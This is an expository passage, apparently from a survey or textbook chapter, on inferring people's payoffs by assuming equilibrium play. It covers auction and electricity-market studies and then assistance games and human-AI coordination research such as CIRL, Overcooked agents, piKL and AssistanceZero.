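Bajari and Hortacsu tested the auction formula on the 1989 experiment that Grundl and Zhu also examined. Dyer, Kagel and Levin ran it with three groups of six MBA students. Each group took part in 28 auctions, and the analysis leaves out the first four. Before each auction, every student learned their value for the object, which was at most $30, and wrote down one bid for an auction with three bidders and another for an auction with six. A coin toss later decided which applied. The data show how the same person, with the same value, bids against two rivals and against five. After each auction, the experimenters wrote all the bids and values on a blackboard.

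Bajari and Hortacsu gave each estimator only the bids and compared the inferred distribution of values with the true one. They tried equilibrium with risk-neutral bidders, who care only about expected money, both with identical bidders and with bidders who may differ. They also tried equilibrium with risk-averse bidders, QRE, and a learning model in which bidders base their beliefs on the bids they have seen on the blackboard. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and the true share of values below a given amount.

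| Model | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, identical risk-neutral bidders | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| Equilibrium, differing risk-neutral bidders | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Equilibrium, risk-averse bidders | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Learning | 13.2 | 5.0 |
| QRE | 11.8 | 10.5 |

The standard model, with identical risk-neutral bidders, did badly with three bidders and well with six. A typical student bid about 81% of the object's value against two rivals and 88% against five. If bids are evenly spread, the formula for inferring values adds 50% to each bid with three bidders and 20% with six, so the inferred values are about 22% and 6% too high, respectively. As a result, many inferred values in the three-bidder auctions were between $30 and $40, although no student's value was above $30.

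The inference improves with more rivals partly because the formula has a smaller correction to make. The students also bid closer to equilibrium, departing from it by an average of $0.94, compared with $2.55 when there were three bidders.

Grundl and Zhu calculated the bid that would have maximized expected earnings against the students' actual bids. In three-bidder auctions, 92% of bids were higher than that. The students were either making a mistake or pursuing something other than expected earnings.

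Risk aversion is one candidate. With θ = ½ in the earlier formula, the amount added to each bid is halved, so the inferred values are about 1% too high with three bidders and 3% too low with six. The risk-averse model therefore had the smallest average gap in both kinds of auction. In their 2003 working paper, Bajari and Hortacsu still preferred the risk-neutral model with differing bidders, because the risk-averse model required them to set θ by hand. When they tried to estimate θ from the bids, the results were implausible in two of the three groups. The estimates from three-bidder auctions implied that ten of the twelve students in those groups had bid more than the object was worth to them, which no student did. The value of ½ came from earlier experiments in which researchers knew the bidders' values, and an economist studying a real auction may have no comparable evidence for choosing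 θ.

Bajari and Hortacsu published the study in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2005. *Are Estimates of Asymmetric First-Price Auction Models Credible?* (Chernomaz and Yoshimoto, 2014) reports that, in the published version, the risk-averse model recovers the values with acceptable accuracy. The two versions agree more than their conclusions suggest, since the risk-averse model already had the smallest average gap in the 2003 working paper. Bajari and Hortacsu counted it against the model there that θ was set by hand.

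Neither of the favoured models describes the students convincingly. The experimenters drew everyone's values from the same distribution, so the model that assumes different distributions is false. Bajari and Hortacsu say that they discovered its advantage by accident, and with six bidders it did slightly worse than the standard model. They suggest that some students may have got a thrill from winning. One student bid about 90% of value in three-bidder auctions, and the model estimated that student's values at 1.23 times the true ones. If the student did enjoy winning that much, the estimate correctly measured what winning was worth to the student but overstated its monetary value.

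Risk aversion doesn't fit consistently either. When Bajari and Hortacsu used the true values to measure each student's risk aversion, on a scale where 0 is neutral, the average was about 0.5 with three bidders and 0.2 with six. A stable attitude to risk shouldn't depend on the number of rivals. The risk-averse model may therefore recover the right values from a wrong explanation of the high bids. That is acceptable if the goal is only to estimate what the object is worth, but a machine that used the inferred risk aversion to make choices for the student could choose badly.

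QRE did worst overall, though it had beaten Nash equilibrium in both earlier tests. Bajari and Hortacsu assumed that values were evenly spread between two unknown limits and estimated those limits. Under QRE, the estimated upper limit was $38 with three bidders, and the estimated lower limit was $8 with six. The true limits were $30 and $0. In a six-bidder auction, a bid below $10 almost never wins, so a student with a value of $1 loses almost nothing by bidding $9. QRE therefore predicts that such students will often bid more than their value. None of them did, perhaps because the rule against it is obvious even when breaking it costs almost nothing.

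Chernomaz and Yoshimoto repeated the test with unequal bidders. Undergraduates at Ohio State University bid in groups of three, with values between $0 and $18.75, over 24 paid rounds. In each round they first bid separately. Two of them then merged into a joint bidder, whose value was the higher of their two values, and competed against the third student. The third student's value stayed the same while the competition changed, so the observer could learn about risk aversion from the change in that student's bid, without setting θ by hand.

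The risk-neutral model again overestimated the bidders' values, and allowing for risk aversion improved the estimates considerably. The best model estimated the shape of the bidders' attitude to risk from the data, within limits set by economic theory. With the more advanced risk-averse models, the estimated values did not differ significantly from the true ones, though the samples were fairly small, which makes such a test easy to pass. The estimates were also less accurate for the joint bidders, who tended to have higher values.

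### Power stations with known costs

Economists often defend the equilibrium assumption for experienced firms with large sums at stake, whereas students in a laboratory may care little about a few cents. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) examined such firms in the Texas electricity market. Generating companies there sold most of their power in advance and used an hourly auction to make up the difference between planned and actual demand. The researchers calculated each firm's marginal cost (the cost of producing slightly more) from its generators' efficiency, fuel prices and pollution permits. Because they also had every firm's bids, they did not need to estimate anything to calculate which bids would have earned each firm the most against its rivals' actual bids.

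The main sample consists of 99 auctions between August 2002 and January 2003, by which time the market had been open for a year. Some firms came much closer to the best response than others. The table covers the market's first year and a half. For six of the twelve main firms, it gives the average amount of power they sold, the amount they would have sold with the most profitable bids, and the share of the available profit they earned. A firm that took part in the auction only to meet its existing contracts would score 0% on this last measure.

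| Firm | Sold (megawatts) | Most profitable amount | Share of available profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 431 | 507 | 79% |
| TXU | 133 | 441 | 39% |
| Calpine | 102 | 408 | 37% |
| Guadalupe Power Partners | 12 | 396 | 6% |
| Tenaska Gateway | 72 | 182 | 41% |
| City of Bryan | 30 | 56 | 45% |

Larger firms tended to bid better, but only Reliant bid close to its best response. TXU owned the most generating capacity but earned less than half of the profit available to it, a smaller share than a municipal utility with under 1% of the state's capacity earned. Most firms asked such high prices that the grid operator bought little from them, even when their power stations were cheap to run.

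The study tests the model of how players behave, not a payoff estimate, because it doesn't infer costs from bids and then check them. But we can work out how such an estimate would err. In one auction, a medium-sized firm with a marginal cost of $43 bid about $35 for part of its output. Its most profitable bid was about $40, or $3 below cost, because it had already promised to supply more power than it had scheduled and so gained from a low price. An observer who assumed the $35 bid was optimal would add the same $3 and infer a cost of about $38, which is too low. For firms that offered almost nothing at any price, the observer would err in the other direction and infer very high costs.

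The firms could have earned more with little effort. The grid operator published the rivals' combined bids after two days. Hortaçsu and colleagues calculate that if TXU had chosen the best response to the bids of three days earlier, it would have earned 97% of the available profit instead of 39%. Every other firm except Reliant would also have gained. Bidding optimally rather than staying out of the auction was worth between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year, depending on the firm. Yet the firms offered no more power in the second year than in the first. The researchers found that neither hidden costs of changing output nor exaggerated capacity could explain the bids.

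A cognitive hierarchy model fitted the firms' behaviour better. Its level-0 firms use the auction only to meet their contracts, whatever their rivals do. Under the model, the smallest firm had about a 50% chance of being level-0 and a 35% chance of being level-1. The model also predicted profits during a two-month outage at a nuclear plant better than a model of best responses did. The researchers could estimate these levels only because they knew the firms' costs. Otherwise, many combinations of cost and behaviour could have explained the same prices.

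### Predictions about a changed game

A second kind of test checks whether inferred payoffs correctly predict what people do when the rules change. Salz and Vespa (2020), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, had laboratory subjects play a game in which two firms repeatedly decide whether to be in a market. A firm pays a fee when it enters and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Both amounts vary at random, and only that firm knows them. When both firms are in the market, each also chooses a high or a low level of production. Both earn more if both choose low, but each can gain in the short run by choosing high.

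Salz and Vespa estimated the payoffs by assuming that subjects followed a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which strategies depend only on who is currently in the market. They used the estimates to predict behaviour in a version of the game with different payoffs, then had subjects play that version. The main threat to the predictions was collusion. Two firms can keep production low if each threatens to punish the other for cheating, but such threats depend on past actions, which Markov strategies exclude. The researchers made collusion tempting. In the treatments where it was sustainable, it could raise profits 75% to 450% above the equilibrium level. In simulations with players who colluded successfully, the estimates and predictions could be badly wrong.

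With real subjects, collusion caused only modest errors in most of the predictions. Many subjects tried to collude, especially when the gains were large, which violated the assumption that strategies ignore the past. But their agreements soon broke down, and afterwards they behaved much as the equilibrium predicts.

A less dramatic departure from equilibrium, which Salz and Vespa call inertia, did more harm. Subjects entered and left the market less often than the equilibrium predicts, and the published version concludes that this can lead to large prediction errors. An observer who assumed equilibrium would infer too high an entry fee from the infrequent entry and too low a scrap value from the infrequent exit. If the true cause is habit or inattention, subjects may not respond to an entry subsidy as those payoffs imply. Salz and Vespa also list earlier comparisons of estimated and true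 payoffs in experiments on job search, bargaining and voter turnout.

### Experience, feedback and stakes

The studies differ in their games, in what they hid and in how they measured error, so comparisons between them are rough.

| Setting | Practice and feedback | Stakes | How well equilibrium did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two games | 200 rounds, with the opponent's choice shown each time | About €24 in total | Average error about 45% larger than the best method's |
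| Three-by-three games | Each game once | About $2.58 in total | Error at least four times the best model's |
| Auctions, three bidders | 28 auctions, with all bids and values shown | An object worth up to $30, minus the winning bid | Values clearly too high |
| Auctions, six bidders | The same | The same | Values nearly right |
| Texas electricity | A year of hourly auctions, with rivals' combined bids published | Millions of dollars a year | One firm of twelve near the best response |

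Practice seems to help, since equilibrium inference did worst, relative to the alternatives, when people had never seen the game before. But practice, feedback and high stakes don't guarantee good play. The Texas firms had thousands of auctions and published data on their rivals to learn from, and most of them still missed more than half of the available profit. A firm may never discover that it is missing out on profit if nobody there calculates what a better bid would have earned. Hortaçsu and colleagues found some evidence that managers' education mattered as well as the size of the firm.

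The auctions with three and six bidders give the cleanest comparison, because the people, the values and the feedback were the same. Equilibrium inference was more accurate with six bidders, and stronger incentives may be part of the reason. Bajari and Hortacsu calculate that a student with a value of $24 loses more by bidding above equilibrium with six bidders than with three. Students' average loss from departing from equilibrium was smaller with six bidders (5 cents per auction, compared with 36 cents with three), but their departures were also smaller. Having more rivals also helps directly, because a sensible bid against five rivals has to be close to the object's value, so the observer can estimate that value closely without an accurate model of the bidder. In Game 1, by contrast, the same departures from equilibrium distort the estimates of some of the row player's payoffs more than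 twice as much as others. Before trusting an estimate, an observer can calculate how far the inferred payoff would move if people's choices were, say, ten percentage points away from equilibrium.

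## Machines that expect people to play an equilibrium

A machine that helps someone is also a player in the game. It infers what the person wants while its own actions affect the outcome, and the person may behave differently because the machine is watching. So it needs a model of how the person plays, to interpret what they have done and to predict what they will do next.

### When only the person knows the reward

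*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a Markov game in which a person and a machine receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the machine's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as the person acts. Later work also calls this an assistance game.

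Because the players share a reward, neither could gain by departing from the pair of strategies that earns the most on average over the possible θ, so that pair is an equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, in some games, a person playing their part in this equilibrium acts differently than they would alone.

In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The machine starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1. A person who ignored the machine would make two of whichever item they preferred, and would make one of each only if θ were exactly ½.

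Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person, and one of each is worth 1. But a machine that sees two staples makes 90 more, worth 45.9, while a machine that sees one of each makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person who makes one of each therefore gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. The total is 51 for making one of each, 92θ for two paperclips, and 92(1 − θ) for two staples, so the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. In the optimal pair of strategies, the person teaches this way and the machine takes "one of each" to mean that the person is nearly indifferent.

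Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people who steered a robot around a grid to show it which places were valuable. An expert who ignored the robot's need to learn went straight to the best place and stayed there, while a teacher also visited the other good places. Across 500 random rewards, the robot learned more from teachers than from experts. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed the person was moderately precise, for much the same reason that a leader learns most from a moderately noisy follower.

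The optimal pair of strategies requires the person and the machine to coordinate in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program the person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead gives efficient algorithms by which both sides learn near-optimal strategies over repeated interactions, though the guarantee still depends on how the person learns.

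### Teachers and people who simply act

A machine that expects a teacher can misread someone who isn't teaching. In an example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), a robot watches a person walk and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It knows that the pavement is always allowed and starts with even odds that the grass is allowed. If the grass is allowed, someone who is simply walking uses the grass and the pavement equally often, but a teacher always uses the grass, to show that it is allowed.

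The person walks on the pavement. A robot that expects someone who is simply walking calculates

P(grass allowed | pavement) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3.

A robot that expects a teacher puts the probability at zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed.

This difference affects the robot's payoff if it later has a chance to cross the grass. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that crossing gains 6 if it is allowed and loses 12 if it is forbidden, and that asking first subtracts 1. If the probability that crossing is allowed is 1/3, asking first yields 1 on average and crossing without asking yields −6, so the first robot asks. The second robot stays off the grass without asking. The table shows the average payoff for each combination, including those where the person walks on the grass.

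| | Person teaches | Person simply walks |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects a teacher | 3 | 1.5 |
| Robot expects someone simply walking | 2.5 | 2.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that these four payoffs come in the same order, apart from possible ties, in every game with a shared payoff. Each robot plays a best response to the kind of person it expects, so it does at least as well with that kind of person as the other robot would. They also assume that a teacher does at least as well as a non-teacher when paired with a robot that doesn't expect teaching. So a robot that wrongly expects a teacher never does better than a robot that fails to recognize one. They conclude that machines that don't expect teaching may be safer to build.

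But the theorem ranks the payoffs, not the losses from mistakes. In the table, the wrong expectation lowers the payoff by 0.5 with a teacher and by 0.75 with someone simply walking. If the penalty for asking were 1.5, the four payoffs would keep their order, but the losses would be 0.75 and 0.375. Which robot is better therefore depends on the payoffs and on how many people teach.

Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points. Some people earned points only for their own path. The others also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their path, so they had a reason to teach. Two simulated robots had to infer from each path which colours were safe. One expected people to teach and the other didn't. As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with people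 who weren't teaching than the other robot did with people who were.

It also did slightly worse than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Earlier researchers had fitted its model of teaching to the same experiment, but only 70% of the people trying to teach matched that model better than they matched a model of someone simply acting. In simulations with this mix of people, the robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still better than the other robot's. Real teachers must therefore have departed from the model in other ways too.

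Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend machines that expect teaching, on the ground that they give people more control. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already in place. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person adds a block and then the robot adds the last one. Someone who ignored the robot would always start at the side for shape A, and half the time for shape B. If a robot that expects such a person initially gives shape A a probability b, then after seeing a block at the side it raises this to

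2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.1, the new probability is only 18%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes shape B. If the person starts on top, the robot puts its block at the side, which also completes shape B, so someone who wants shape A can't get it. If the person doesn't start on top, a robot that expects a teacher completes shape A, because it infers that anyone who wanted shape B would have started there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward.

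This result comes from calculation, not tests with real users, and it depends on people actually signalling. If only 10% of people want shape A and nobody teaches, the robot that expects teaching builds the wrong shape 45% of the time, because half of the people who want shape B start at the side. The other robot builds the wrong shape only 10% of the time, but it does so for everyone who wants shape A.

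### Agents that practise with themselves

Machines can also misjudge their partners even when everyone knows the reward. An agent trained by playing a game with copies of itself learns a best response to its own behaviour, so training tends towards an equilibrium. The agent then acts as if any new partner will play the other half of that equilibrium.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why wrongly expecting people to play an equilibrium matters more when players cooperate. In a zero-sum game, a person's mistakes help the machine. In one of their examples, a machine that expects a payoff of 3 gets 7 because its opponent errs. In another, where the players share the payoff, the machine aims for 8 but gets 1 because its partner errs.

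They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a plate, and every soup earns the team 20 points. A later paper, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), shows how specialized such agents become by comparing their average scores with the partners they trained with and with partners trained separately in the same way.

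| Kitchen | Training partner | Separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 |

Both partners in these games are skilled, but agents that practise only with themselves rarely meet the situations that a different partner creates. *OvercookedV2* (2025) attributes most of the failure to this gap. Separately trained agents worked well together in the original kitchens once their training included more of these situations.

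Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing together, about 16 games in each of five kitchens, and trained a program to imitate them. They then trained an agent to work with this imitation and compared it with two others, one trained with copies of itself and one trained in a small group of agents. Each of 60 people played in every kitchen with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant.

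The advantage was smaller than in simulations with models that imitated people. The researchers had also left out 41 games, many of which involved people mostly getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over the agent trained with copies of itself was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

The agents' behaviour helps explain the scores. In one kitchen, the agents trained with copies of themselves used only the top pot, and waited there for soup while the person filled the other one. In Coordination Ring, they acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people's ability to adapt to such habits made the advantage smaller than in the simulations.

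### Staying close to human play

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres and all move at once. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that a program called DORA, which learned without human data, became superhuman at a two-player version but played the full game poorly with any agent other than itself. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected result whatever the opponent does, but it gives no such guarantee with seven players.

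Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL, which searches for an equilibrium but penalizes strategies for departing from human play. The penalty leads each player to choose action a with probability proportional to

h(a) · exp(λ · u(a)),

where h(a) is how often a program trained to imitate people would choose the action, u(a) is the action's average payoff, and λ is the precision. At λ = 0 the rule copies the imitation, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. If people choose one of two actions 20% of the time and it is better by 1 point, the rule chooses it 40% of the time at λ = 1. The rule is the same as in logit quantal response equilibrium, except that it starts from human habits instead of treating all actions alike.

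In Diplomacy, this method predicted people's moves at least as well as imitation did and played much better. The 2022 paper built on it to train new agents, two of which joined a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. But Diplomacy rewards winning, so a high score isn't evidence that an agent understands what other players want. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the method to cooperation, using a range of precisions to represent people of different skill levels.

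### An assistant that learns what to build

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on small problems, with about ten possible rewards. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created an assistant that helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. The assistant isn't shown the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Each correct block adds a point to the score, and each incorrect block subtracts one.

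Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the person and train the assistant to play a best response to it, rather than to look for an equilibrium. A standard learning method failed, probably because an assistant that doesn't yet know what the person plans to build mostly loses points by building, and so learns to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from choosing actions. One part of its network predicts the person's plan, another predicts their next action, and the assistant uses both predictions to simulate possible futures before it acts.

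Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person, using recordings of five people. The table shows three of the models. Prediction error is higher when a model gives a lower probability to what people did.

| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal builder | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
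| Real people | – | 80% |

The near-optimal builder was much too fast and predicted people badly. The imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated, so it fell behind. The piKL model was slightly worse at predicting actions but built about as quickly as people do. Assistants trained with piKL models also worked best across the full set of simulated people.

With a simulated builder, the final assistant cut the actions the builder needed from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house itself. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper cut them only to 241. Laidlaw and colleagues then had real people build the same house alone and with each of three helpers. On a five-point scale, people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant's 1.7 and a human expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero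 than when building alone. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had placed several wrong blocks and the person broke one or two, it would break the rest.

### Does a better partner model solve the problem?

AssistanceZero supports the view that a machine needs a better model of its partner more than a better equilibrium concept. The study with real people doesn't test this directly, because it didn't include an assistant trained with the near-optimal builder. The Overcooked experiments did test agents trained with different partners by pairing them with real people, and the results give some reason to doubt that the best partner model is the one that most resembles a person.

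Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved each one at the beginning, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent to work with all the saved versions. In games with 114 people, the new agent served more soups than an agent trained on imitated human play, which did better than one trained with copies of itself. People also preferred working with the new agent.

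This result depended on training with unskilled partners. In tests with a program that imitated people, the new agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. The comparison put the human model at a disadvantage, however, because Strouse and colleagues built it from half of the data from five games per kitchen. They showed that training with a wide range of artificial partners can work better than training with a model of a narrow sample of people, but a larger sample might have done better.

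Their method also requires a known reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) tested an agent of this kind with a person who wanted to cook only with tomatoes. The agent added onions anyway, which made the soups worthless. Its training partners had differed in skill and habits, but they all had the same goal.

More accurate predictions don't always help a machine infer what someone wants. Milli and Dragan give an example with two possible rewards and nine recorded actions. Six of the actions are each possible under only one reward, so they reveal the person's reward however well a model predicts them. The other three are possible under both rewards, and the choice of model affects the inference only for those three. A model can therefore predict the nine actions better overall and still be worse at inferring the reward.

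Newer studies use human participants to test assistants and user models. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people played Overcooked with four agents, and half the people preferred the agent that adapted to its partner during play. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) recruited people for a shopping task. Some acted as assistants, for comparison with AI models, and others acted as users, to check whether the paper's simulated user was realistic.

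Even an accurate model of people can become outdated, because people adapt to the machine. A designer could record people using an assistant, retrain the assistant on the recordings, and repeat. If this process settled, each side would be responding well to the other, so they would be close to an equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one. In Coordination Ring, people learned to give way to agents that wouldn't move. A machine that inferred rewards from those games without accounting for how the agents behaved could conclude that people like to step aside.
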